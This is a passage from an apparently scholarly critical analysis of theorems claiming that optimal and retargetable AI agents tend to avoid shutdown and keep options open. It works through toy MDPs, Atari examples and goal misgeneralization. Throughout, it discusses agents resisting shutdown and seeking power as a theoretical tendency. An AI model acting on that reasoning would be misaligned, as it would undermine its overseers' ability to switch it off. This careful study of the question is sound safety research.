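When γ = 1, what happens on the way to a lasting outcome no longer matters, and the symmetry is much easier to find. Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Formally, each is the limit, as γ approaches 1, of a visit distribution multiplied by 1 − γ. If the agent goes to off, its share of discounted time at start is 0.1 when γ = 0.9, 0.01 when γ = 0.99, and 0 in the limit. Only three recurrent state distributions remain in the five-state example, with all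 the time spent at off, at A, or at B.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent distributions that the agent can reach from the same state, D₁ and D₂. It has two conditions:

- D₁ contains a copy of D₂;
- the other non-dominated recurrent distributions involve none of the states that appear in D₁ or D₂.

For most reward functions, average-optimal policies (those that maximise long-run average reward) are then at least as likely to end up in D₁ as in D₂. If D₁ also has a non-dominated distribution outside the copy, the reverse claim is false. Proposition 6.12 gives the matching result for POWER at γ = 1. It requires only that the recurrent distributions available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from the other.

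In the five-state example, D₁ consists of A and B, and D₂ consists of off. Exchanging off and A gives a copy of D₂ inside D₁, with B left over. There are no other recurrent distributions, so the theorem applies without a countdown. It guarantees only that off cannot be best more often than A and B combined. If the rewards at off, A and B are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so off is best exactly one third of the time.

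Turner and colleagues expect this symmetry to be common in reinforcement learning, where environments are often built from repeated parts. If a robot can move freely between three similar rooms, its long-run possibilities divide into three matching sets, one for each room. The theorem shows that the robot tends to end up in some pair of rooms rather than in the third. The sets must match exactly, so irregular chance events can break the symmetry. A corollary shows that average-optimal policies tend to avoid a terminal state, such as shutdown, when they could end up in other states and stay there.

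The theorem is about where the agent ends up, which may not determine its route. In the five-state example it does, because ending at A or B requires going to hub. But a robot that tends not to stay forever in the middle of a room may still walk through it. POWER is continuous, so a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists at discount rates just below 1, if they are close enough. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the result for average-optimal policies also carries over to such rates.

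### When seeking POWER is a detour

Actions leading to more POWER are not always optimal for most reward functions, as Turner and colleagues prove with a four-state environment. The following layout gives their figures. From s₁ the agent can go north to s₂ or north-east to s₃. It can stay at s₂ or move to s₃, and it can stay at s₃ or move to s₄, which is terminal.

With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, s₂ has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can still settle in any of three states. At s₃ only two remain, so its POWER is 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more POWER, but it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for going north-east.

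This is because going to s₂ is worthwhile only for an agent that will stay there. Suppose the rewards are 0.2 at s₂, 0.9 at s₃ and 0.5 at s₄, with γ = 0.9. Going straight to s₃ and staying there earns 8.1, while going through s₂ first earns 7.47, because the agent spends a step at a lower reward. The same is true when s₄ has the highest reward. Since each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward, going north to s₂ is a detour two times out of three.

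The loss is small for a farsighted agent and doesn't change its average reward, but it still determines which action is optimal at any discount rate just below 1. POWER averages how well the agent could do from a state, whereas optimality depends only on which action is best, even by a tiny margin. The two still differ when the rewards are rearranged. Going north seeks at least as much POWER for most distributions, but it is not true that going north is optimal for most of them.

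The two measures favour different actions here because both routes lead to s₃ and s₄. Turner and colleagues show that POWER and average-optimality favour the same action at a fork, where the actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other, as in the choice between off and hub. They think such forks are reasonably common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

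## How much depends on the choice of states, rewards and environment?

The model in the five-state example has two ways to stay on, A and B, and one way to be off. Describing the same machine differently can change this two-to-one ratio. Under one very permissive description of goals, the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

### Goals about histories

Suppose a machine has two buttons, left and right, and an episode lasts three steps. At the first step, the left button switches the machine off and the right button leaves it on. While the machine is on, its display shows the last button the agent pressed. Once it is off, the display stays dark and the agent's later presses do nothing.

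Suppose the agent's utility function can assign any number to each complete history of actions and observations. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such histories, of which four begin with shutdown and four with staying on. If the eight utilities all differ, each history has the highest utility under one eighth of the utility functions in the orbit, so shutdown is best under half of them.

Now suppose that utility depends only on what the display showed. Shutdown always produces the history "dark, dark, dark". Staying on can produce four others, because the agent can still choose between left and right twice, so shutdown is best one time in five.

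If only the final display matters, the possible outcomes are dark, left and right, and shutdown is best one time in three. This is the five-state example again, since long-run average reward also depends only on where the agent ends up. Longer episodes make the three cases diverge:

| What utility depends on | Outcomes after shutdown and after staying on, 3 steps | Shutdown is best, 3 steps | Shutdown is best, 10 steps |
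|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 4 and 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Observations | 1 and 4 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 513 |
| Final observation | 1 and 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

The first row shows no tendency because the swapping proof works in both directions. Exchanging each history that begins with shutdown for one that begins with staying on turns every utility function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and vice versa, so each orbit contains equal numbers of both. The optimal behaviour for a randomly chosen utility function of this kind would probably look like aimless twitching.

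In the second row, the single dark history can trade places with any of the others, so each utility function that favours shutdown has many partners that don't. Turner and colleagues had asked whether a million suitable exchanges would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that they do, as long as the exchanges produce different members of the orbit. With n such exchanges, at least n times as many members favour the larger set as the smaller one. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarises this as a rule that a greater proportion of goals lead to power-seeking as the power at stake grows.

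The tie in the first row also depends on the odd assumption that an agent can still choose between buttons after it has been switched off. If the agent can do nothing after shutdown, one history follows shutdown and four follow staying on, even when utility depends on actions. The first row is therefore a much better model of a program that keeps sending commands to a machine that no longer obeys than of a program that has stopped running.

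Letting rewards depend on actions does not by itself remove the tendency. Suppose off, A and B each offer two actions, and the reward function gives a separate number to every state-action pair. An agent that maximises average reward will settle on the best of the six pairs, two of which belong to off, so off is still best one time in three. The tendency disappears when the reward function can freely reward whole sequences of actions.

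### Adding a record of the agent's actions

The definition of a state can also introduce that freedom. In any environment, adding a complete record of the agent's actions to each state doesn't change what the agent can do, but two different courses of action then never lead to the same state, because their records differ. If the agent also has the same number of actions in every state, and rewards are drawn independently for each state, no action leads to more POWER than any other.

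Some environments contain a record of the agent's actions without anyone adding it. If the laws of an environment are deterministic and reversible, and a state specifies the position and motion of every atom, then one could work backwards from the state to find out what the agent did, unless two actions had exactly the same effect.

One can object to the whole method on the grounds that adding a record makes no practical difference, so it should not abolish instrumental convergence, and a count that changes so much must be weighing the wrong goals. Defenders can reply that reward functions which ignore the record still favour the same behaviour. The record only adds a huge number of new reward functions, most of which reward particular sequences of actions, and these far outnumber the old ones. The theorems take the choice of goals as given, so both sides can accept the mathematics and still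 disagree about which goals belong in the count.

In practice, an agent's sensors would not detect most of the atoms. If its goals depend only on what it observes, most traces of its past actions are irrelevant to those goals, so the second row of the table applies instead of the first.

### Could "off" be many states?

Another objection is that anyone can seemingly get the answer they want by drawing the diagram with a different number of states. If off were three states that the agent could choose among, they would outnumber A and B, and shutdown would be best three times in five.

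The choice of states is limited in a video game such as Pac-Man, because once engineers have fixed what the agent receives as input and which actions it can take, the rules of the game determine the rest of the MDP. Turner and colleagues consider a position where going left means immediate death by a ghost, while other moves keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score. If the agent receives the game screen as its input, this death can't be counted as a vast number of different states, because it produces only one screen.

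But engineers still have to choose the inputs and actions. Predictions about future systems therefore depend on assumptions about which designs they will use, as well as which rewards they will specify.

Splitting the off state into many also makes little difference unless the agent can choose among them. Suppose that chance picks one of a very large number of off states, and that all rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then a single option with an expected reward of about 1/2. It is best only if A and B are both below 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. The split makes shutdown less likely to be best, because the agent can't pick the off state with the highest reward.

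### Consistent preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory, makes precise Omohundro's claim that a consistent system would behave as if it maximised expected utility. It applies to any agent whose preferences among lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, meet certain consistency conditions.

The counting argument works for preference orderings as well as utility functions. Swapping two outcomes throughout an ordering has the same effect as swapping their utilities, so the counts are the same.

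We can infer much less from consistency alone, because any behaviour is consistent with some preferences over complete histories. A robot that twitches for ever is a perfect maximiser if that history has a utility of 1 and all others have 0. Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles is also consistent if she wants the drive itself, so his argument needs preferences about outcomes. If we know that an agent has consistent preferences about outcomes, and we give equal weight to all the ways of rearranging them, we have some reason to expect it to keep its options open in the environments that the theorems cover.

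### Rewards built from features

Engineers can't write down a separate reward for each of a trillion states, so they usually reward a few features, such as the number of dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Most rearrangements of such a reward function would be so complicated that nobody would specify them. Keeping the features fixed and rearranging their weights is more realistic.

The result then depends on the features. In the five-state example, with average reward:

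- If A contains a gold coin, B a silver coin and off a copper coin, and each metal has its own weight, then the three weights can trade places freely. Off is best one time in three if the weights differ.
- If off contains no coin, its reward is always zero. Off is best when gold and silver both have negative weights, and swapping two negative weights doesn't change that. Every member of such an orbit favours off, so the claim that most favour hub is false.
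- If the reward depends only on whether the machine is on or off, there are only two weights to exchange, and each side wins half the time. This would remain true if hub led to a thousand outcomes instead of two.

Features can also strengthen the tendency. If the agent could choose between two off states, one with a red light and one with a green light, there would be two off states to set against A and B. But if the reward function doesn't depend on the light's colour, the two off states count as one, and off is again optimal only one time in three.

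Negative weights don't always produce a passive agent, though. If the goal is to finish a strategy game with as few resources as possible, an agent that starts with very little can just spend it, but one that starts with a huge stock might build factories to use it up faster, or defeat an opponent who could stop it.

The swapping proof works for any restricted family of goals as long as swapping a goal in the family always produces another goal in the family. Turner and Tadepalli build this into their definitions by counting only rearrangements in a permitted set. This makes the theorem more realistic, but its result then depends heavily on which set is permitted. For example, if engineers could specify only goals that favour shutdown, the permitted set would contain no other goals to count.

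### Which kind of goal would a real system have?

One answer is that useful systems will have goals about outcomes. People want AI to cure a disease or close a sale, and they care much less about the exact actions it takes. Turner and Tadepalli note that a system which can be redirected only among actions, rather than among final outcomes, seems less concerning but also less useful in practice. Simplicity might also favour this answer. If we gave more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, a goal that rewards one particular sequence of a thousand actions would count for little, because it takes a long description. But some goals about actions, such as always pressing the left button, also have short descriptions.

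People also want systems to follow rules of conduct, such as waiting for permission and not lying. An agent that judges each action by whether it follows such rules, rather than by its later effects, has no reason to preserve its options.

Many goals combine the two. Suppose an agent values A at 0.9 and being off at 0.6, and subtracts a penalty if it resists an order to shut down. It will obey if the penalty is 0.5, because 0.9 − 0.5 is less than 0.6, but not if the penalty is 0.2. If the agent later finds an outcome worth 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 is no longer enough. The penalty has to be larger than the difference in value between the best outcome the agent could get by resisting and being off.

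A chatbot could have a tendency towards power or not, depending on how we model it. Suppose its state is the text of the conversation so far, and it can always write another message, even after the customer has left. Nothing it writes affects what it can write later, so it belongs in the first row of the table and has no tendency towards power. This holds even if one of its messages causes chaos in the outside world, because the model doesn't include the outside world. But suppose its goal is for customers to actually pay money. The model must then include the bank and anyone who could stop the payments, and some messages may leave the chatbot with much more influence than others.

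Turner later came to doubt that reward functions reveal much about a real system's goals. In 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, his post on the scaling result. He stood by the post's narrow technical claims but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, because rewards in reinforcement learning usually serve to update the network that chooses the agent's actions, and the network doesn't necessarily adopt them as goals. If he is right, even a perfect list of the reward functions engineers might write would not establish which goals their systems end up with.

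### Almost a copy

The theorems also place conditions on the environment, and the need for an exact copy is probably the hardest to meet. In the five-state example with average reward, the outcome at off has an exact counterpart in A. But if moves from hub go wrong one time in a hundred, so that an agent heading for A ends up in B and vice versa, the agent can no longer be certain of reaching either state. Going to off still leads to one state with certainty, and no exchange of states can turn that into a 99 per cent chance of one state and a 1 per cent chance of another. Theorem 6.13 then no longer applies, because there is no exact copy.

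The conclusion of the theorem is now false as well. Take a reward of 0 at one state and 1 at the other four. This orbit has five members:

- If the 0 is at off, hub is better.
- If the 0 is at A or B, off is better, because it earns 1 and the best course through hub earns 0.99.
- If the 0 is at start or hub, the two sides are equal.

Off is better than hub for two of the reward functions in this orbit, and hub is better for one. Before the change, off would have tied with the better of A and B when the 0 was at A or B, so hub would have been better for one reward function and off for none.

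In most respects little has changed. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that off is best rises from 0.333 to about 0.337. The original argument also still holds approximately. If a reward function favours off by more than 2 per cent of the range of rewards, swapping the rewards of off and A still produces one that favours hub. The exact theorem fails because "most" counts a tiny advantage the same as a large one and has to hold in every orbit. Turner and colleagues leave a general treatment of "almost similar" sets to future work. The small example suggests that such a result is possible, but more irregular environments would require larger margins, and a large margin would make the result much less informative.

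### Options that overlap

Theorem 6.13 also requires that the agent's other options involve none of the states being compared. Suppose the agent can end up at off, at A, or in a gamble that leads to A or a new state C with equal probability. With uniform rewards, off is best with probability 5/12, A with probability 1/3 and the gamble with probability 1/4. Off is more likely to be best than A even though A is its exact counterpart, because the gamble can also lead to A.

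This happens because the gamble replaces A as the best option more often than it replaces off. When A has a high reward, the gamble often does too, and it beats A whenever C has a higher reward than A. Putting A and the gamble in the same set solves this. The theorem then applies and correctly favours that set, which contains the best option with probability 7/12. The result covers staying on as a whole, so it can't be used to predict whether the agent will choose A.

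### Hidden information and infinite environments

In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in, but real agents usually don't, and an option they can't identify may be of little use to them. Suppose hub comes in two versions that look the same and are equally likely. In one, the left button leads to A and the right button to B, and in the other the buttons are reversed. Either button gives the agent an even chance of A or B. With uniform rewards, off is best half the time, even though two outcomes lie beyond hub. If the agent could tell the versions apart, off would again be best only one third of the time.

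Turner and colleagues say that most real-world tasks are partially observable, meaning that the agent sees only part of the state, and that their proofs don't cover such tasks. Turner and Tadepalli remove much of this restriction by working with lotteries over outcomes, which may be states, whole histories or the receipt of an object. In a partially observable environment, the outcomes can be histories of observations, and each policy is then a lottery over those histories. If the environment is deterministic and starts in a known state, each policy leads to exactly one history, and any such history can be swapped with any other, so a larger set of histories always contains a copy of a smaller one.

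Irregular chance events remain a problem, because the lotteries may not match. We lack a general condition for when a realistic partially observed environment contains enough matching lotteries. Turner and Tadepalli's semi-formal analysis of one video game took several pages of proofs, and they hope further lemmas will make such proofs quicker.

Infinite environments raise a different difficulty, because it may be meaningless to call one set of options larger than another. Suppose off leads to an endless list of final states and hub leads to two such lists. The states on the single list can be paired one-to-one with those on the other two, with none left over. Each side then contains a copy of the other, so the swapping proof works equally well in both directions. Turner and Tadepalli point out that their main counting theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they don't see how to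 apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

Any real agent arguably considers only a finite number of plans and outcomes, which may be enough to apply the theorems to the agent's own model of the world. The number of plans and outcomes then depends on which plans the agent thinks of. If it never thinks of a way to avoid shutdown, its model contains no such option.

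### From options to money

The step from abstract options to ordinary resources is also unproved. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes resources, information and cognitive enhancement as clear ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the options available with more resources contain a copy of those available with fewer, as the theorems require.

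To apply the power-seeking theorems to wealth, we would have to show that a rich agent's options include a counterpart for each of a poor agent's options. This is easy if the rich agent can leave its money unspent without any disadvantage. It is harder if wealth attracts thieves, rivals or regulators, because the poor agent may then be the only one that can be left alone.

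## Do the results need optimal agents?

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument works without optimality as long as the agent's decision procedure is retargetable. They call a procedure retargetable if its choices move from one set of outcomes to another when we rearrange the agent's goal or some other setting.

### Three outcomes in Pac-Man

Their simplest example reduces the Pac-Man position to three endings: death by the ghost, a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent gives these endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each cell below lists the utilities of the ghost, the cherry and the apple:

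| Ghost is best | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

With average reward, this example is the same as the five-state one, except that the ghost replaces the off state. The six cells make up the whole orbit, and each of the two arrangements that favour death corresponds to two that favour survival.

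The count requires only that swapping two utilities changes the agent's choice. Many agents that don't maximise anything also have this property.

### The definition and the theorem

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Here A contains the ghost and B contains the two fruits. Let θ be the setting we can change, such as a utility function, and let Θ be the set of permitted settings. A setting favours A if it makes the agent more likely to end up in A than in B.

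A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The pairing used in the swapping proof then shows that each orbit contains at least as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

The stronger version uses n permutations. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations that meet three conditions whenever we apply them to members that favour A:

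1. every permutation produces a setting that favours B;
2. every setting produced is in Θ;
3. two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting members.

Under the conditions of Theorem 3.6, the scaling result from the last section, at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

To prove it, suppose that k members of an orbit favour A. A permutation never sends two settings to the same one, so each of the n permutations produces k different settings, all of which favour B. The third condition ensures that these n groups don't overlap, so at least nk members of the orbit favour B. Therefore, at most one in every n + 1 members favours A.

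The proof is short because the first condition assumes most of what we want to know. Showing that a particular procedure meets the conditions is harder.

### Which procedures qualify?

Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options is n-fold retargetable if B contains n copies of A and the exchanges only rearrange the agent's options. This covers agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, and Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to e^(u/T), where u is its utility and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is.

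The table shows how several procedures behave across the six Pac-Man arrangements. The last row is an addition to their examples.

| Procedure | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |
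| Pick at random among utilities of 3 or more | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Check the ghost first and accept any utility of 3 or more | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The minimiser behaves like the maximiser because it also has to stay alive to reach either fruit. An agent using Boltzmann choice picks the best outcome with a probability of 0.993 at temperature T = 1. At T = 20, it picks the ghost with a probability of only about 0.42 even when the ghost has the highest utility, so it is more likely to pick a fruit in all six arrangements.

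Random choice satisfies the definition trivially. It picks a fruit two times in three whatever the utilities are, so no setting favours the ghost and needs redirecting. A procedure that always picked the cherry would qualify for the same reason, although it isn't retargetable in the ordinary sense. The procedure that always picks the ghost, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", fails because no permutation changes its choice.

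Random choice here means choosing an outcome at random and then bringing it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. If a Pac-Man player pressed random buttons, the ghosts would probably catch Pac-Man early.

The setting can be something other than a utility function. In another of their examples it is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent picks the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers redirects the agent, so the procedure is 5-fold retargetable. That five-to-one ratio depends on how the designer assigned numbers to choices, not on how many fruits there are. If the numbers 1 to 5 all led to the ghost, the agent would choose death under most settings.

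### Agents that settle for good enough

Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficers, agents that accept any sufficiently good outcome, also tend to seek power. They define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all outcomes whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

Its strength depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 qualifies, so the satisficer acts like a maximiser. With a threshold of 0, all three outcomes qualify and the agent picks a fruit two times in three. Turner and Tadepalli use a threshold of 3, so the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. The ghost is one of these in four of the six arrangements, and the agent is then equally likely to pick it or the qualifying fruit. In the other two, the agent always picks a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli describe two thirds of the arrangements as strictly favouring fruit, but their figures give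 only one third. The theorem still holds, because no arrangement favours the ghost.

The result also depends on how "satisficer" is defined. Many people would use the word for an agent that considers outcomes one at a time and takes the first acceptable one. Suppose such an agent checks the ghost first, with a threshold of 3. It then accepts the ghost, and dies, in four of the six arrangements. The general result doesn't apply because this agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches as well as on the utilities. Shutting down is often a short and simple plan, so a real agent of this kind might well consider it early.

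### A learner with five actions

Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a simple learning algorithm. They apply it to the first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Set A contains only "down", and set B contains the other four actions.

The algorithm treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions and observes the reward of each. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it explores a different one. Each action always gives the same reward, so the learner only has to try an action once to know its value. If one action is strictly best, the learner finds it within T trials with probability at least

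1 − (1 − ε/4)^T.

With ε = 0.1 and T = 100, this is about 92 per cent, so the learner ends up behaving much like a maximiser. Swapping the reward of down with that of any other action redirects the learner to that action, and Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the algorithm is 4-fold retargetable.

The proof needs one more assumption than the paper states. The paper allows any starting estimates, but the proof relies on symmetry between the actions. Suppose all the starting estimates are negative and the one for down is the least negative. Down and jump each have a reward of 1, and the other actions have a reward of 0. The learner will probably try down immediately, but there is a small chance that it never tries jump, so it is slightly more likely to settle on down than on jump.

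This orbit has ten members, one for each pair of actions that could share the top reward. The four pairs that include down slightly favour down, and the other six favour B. The claimed four-to-one ratio would require at least sixteen pairs favouring B, so it fails. With equal starting estimates, the four pairs become exact ties, so none favours down and the ratio holds.

The same example limits one of their conjectures. They expect that, under "rather mild conditions", a procedure that approaches a retargetable one as it runs for longer will show the same tendency after some finite time. This would cover value iteration, a standard method that computes an optimal policy through repeated approximation. But the learner with unequal estimates approaches a fair tie and still leans towards down after any finite number of trials, so the mild conditions would have to exclude such cases.

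### From one half to three quarters

The n-fold theorem also strengthens the earlier results about optimal policies. For the agent above that can shut down or settle in one of three positions, Turner and colleagues had shown that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli raise this to at least three quarters.

The improvement comes from counting all three alternatives to shutdown. If shutdown has strictly the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of each of the other three positions gives three different reward functions that favour staying on. Shutdown is therefore strictly best for at most one reward function in four. The rest include ties.

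By the same argument, if there were a million alternatives, shutdown would be strictly best for fewer than one reward function in a million. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that something similar may be true of dying immediately in Pac-Man.

But the alternatives have to form complete copies. Suppose the agent could stay off in either of two states and stay on in any of three. The three on states have room for only one complete copy of the two off states, so the theorem guarantees only that staying on is favoured at least as often as staying off. If all five rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, an on state has the highest reward three times in five. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but have not proved, that a three-to-two ratio holds in such cases.

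### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's largest example is about whether an agent leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose first that its reward depends only on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps, and that every screen can have its own reward. An agent that leaves can reach many more screens, because the other rooms look different and it can have different items and scores. They do not count the screens, but the difference is hard to doubt. If L screens require leaving and S do not, the theorem applies with n equal to L/S, rounded down.

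An agent could leave the room, return, and end on a screen that it could also have reached by staying. That agent has still left the room, so this possibility makes the conclusion safer.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider the more realistic case of rewards based on the items the agent holds at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. If the agent stays in the first room, it can end with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, its options include ending with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Because the key's weight can be swapped with each of the other three, they prove a ratio of at least three to one for an agent that maximises this reward.

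That proof depends on how the agent breaks ties. If all the weights are negative, the agent does best by ending with an empty inventory, which it can do in any room. The maximiser in the proof picks at random among all the screens that show an empty inventory, and most of those are outside the first room. A trained agent with nothing to gain would probably stay where it started. Turner and Tadepalli recognise this problem for the case where all the weights are zero, and for trained agents they assume different positive weights.

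They then compare learning algorithms. DQN, or deep Q-network, is an early method that combined reinforcement learning with a neural network. In published tests the standard version scored zero in this game, so it never picked up even the first key. Because DQN collects no items, it would stay in the first room however the items were weighted, so nobody can retarget it away from that room.

Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, stores ways to return to places it has reached. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable, because it could discover more items and learn to collect whichever had the highest weights. This is plausible, but they did not train any agents to test it.

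They imagine an algorithm between these two that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. They argue that if it stays for the key, swapping the weights of key and sword will make it leave. But they also list a sword and a key together as an inventory it can end with. When both weights are positive, the pair is worth more than the key alone, so an agent that knows how to get both would leave without the swap. The example still shows how exploration creates a reason to leave.

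### Would better training produce power-seeking agents?

Turner and Tadepalli think better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. A general-purpose method must be able to train agents for many different tasks, which suggests that changing the reward can lead to many different outcomes. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 posed no danger because they could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

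They predict, in what they explicitly call speculation, that advanced reinforcement learning will train power-seeking agents under most reward settings. The prediction assumes that a highly capable agent pursues goals of its own that it acquired in training, and that different rewards produce different goals. The theorem doesn't establish either assumption.

The comparison of DQN and Go-Explore gives some support to the claim about better methods. An agent can't learn to pursue an outcome it never discovers in training, and better exploration removes that obstacle. But leaving the first room of a game is power-seeking only in the sense that it keeps more options open. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the original theorem to apply to its extensions. His criticisms about the gap between keeping options open and disempowering humanity do apply, because dropping the optimality assumption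 doesn't close that gap. Some power-seeking is also welcome. Turner and Tadepalli point out that people would want a robotic mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation.

It also matters whether training can redirect outcomes or only actions. Suppose the agent in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it immediately goes down. The bandit result implies that most reward functions lead the learner to choose some other first action, so most lead to death. If the reward instead depends on where the agent ends up, most reward functions favour going down, because the agent can reach more outcomes if it survives. The same theorem supports both conclusions, so we have to know which kind of redirection a training method allows before using the theorem to predict power-seeking.

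The requirement that Θ contain the rearranged settings is just as important. In Montezuma's Revenge, replacing arbitrary rewards for screens with four item weights reduced the guaranteed ratio from a potentially enormous number to three. A narrower Θ can remove the guarantee altogether, as with the coins in the last section.

Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot can ask for a clean kitchen, bathroom or hallway, but always reward it for finishing the job and then switching off. They can easily retarget it from one room to another, but every reward they get by swapping rooms still favours switching off. To make the robot stay on, they would have to swap the rewards for being off and being on, which they would have no reason to do.

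Turner and Tadepalli could reply that people will also want AI for long, difficult projects, where the reward depends on results that an early shutdown would prevent. Rewards for such projects might well meet the condition. But one would have to show this for the rewards that designers might actually use, and it is not enough that a training method works for many tasks.

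## Will a trained agent avoid shutdown in situations it has not seen?

Designers can only apply a reward function to the situations that come up in training. What the agent does elsewhere depends on what it has learned, and several goals may fit its training equally well. Two theorems about this problem seem at first to conflict. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, most of these goals make an agent avoid shutdown in a completely new situation. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves that if near-optimal agents shut down in one environment, they also shut down in others that are similar enough.

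### Goals that training can't rule out

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent that has learned to reach the coin earns the same reward as one that has learned to reach the end. The two agents behave differently only when the coin is somewhere else. Krakovna and Kramar cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which the coin was moved and the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, even though it received correct feedback in training.

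Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They call a reward function a training-compatible goal if, in every visited state, the action the trained agent takes is the best one according to that function. Training cannot rule out such goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of them, which need not be the reward function its designers used.

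For example, suppose designers train a robot in a kitchen, where it can go from a bench to one of two lasting outcomes, "clean" and "dirty", and it learns to go to clean. They then put it in the five-state example, none of whose states came up in training. A reward function is training-compatible if it gives clean at least as high a reward as dirty. It can assign any rewards to start, off, hub, A and B.

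### Swapping rewards on unseen states

Suppose the robot has a training-compatible goal that makes shutdown optimal at start. Swapping the rewards of off and A leaves the robot's behaviour in the kitchen optimal, so the new goal is also training-compatible. But the robot may now have a reason to go through hub. This is the same pairing argument as before, with the training-compatible goals as the permitted settings in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable procedures.

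The proof requires that the swap always changes the robot's choice. Krakovna and Kramar ensure this by counting the reward for shutdown only once, when the agent arrives, while the agent can collect the reward of a recurrent state again and again. A state is recurrent if some policy is certain to return to it. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to such a state, where a visit at step t counts as γ^(t−1). If V is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, the argument has two steps:

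- If shutdown is optimal, r(off) ≥ V × r(A), so off has a higher reward than A.
- After the swap, staying on earns at least V times the old reward of off, while shutdown earns only the old reward of A. Staying on is therefore better.

(I have left out a factor of γ that appears on both sides. The argument also needs at least one positive reward, because otherwise all the options tie.)

In the five-state example, the agent first reaches A at step 2 and can stay there, so V = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. The table shows one goal that favours shutdown and the two goals we get by swapping off's reward with A's or B's. The rewards at start and hub are zero.

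| off | A | B | Value of shutting down | Best value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 7.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 7.29 |

If there are n recurrent states with V above 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour staying on, and no two shutdown-favouring goals share a partner. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is two thirds when n = 2 and 99 per cent when n = 99. Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the training-compatible goals.

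The count includes more states when the discount rate is higher. If the agent can stay in a state it first reaches after d steps, then V = γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). V is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

### The reward for shutting down

Shutdown is optimal much less often if the agent collects the reward for it only once. Suppose all rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent keeps collecting the reward for being off, as in Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is optimal with a probability of 0.35. If it collects that reward only once, the probability falls to about 0.001. With a one-time shutdown reward, a sufficiently farsighted agent will stay on for any non-negative goal that gives a positive reward to some recurrent state it can reach, and we can show this without swapping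 rewards between states.

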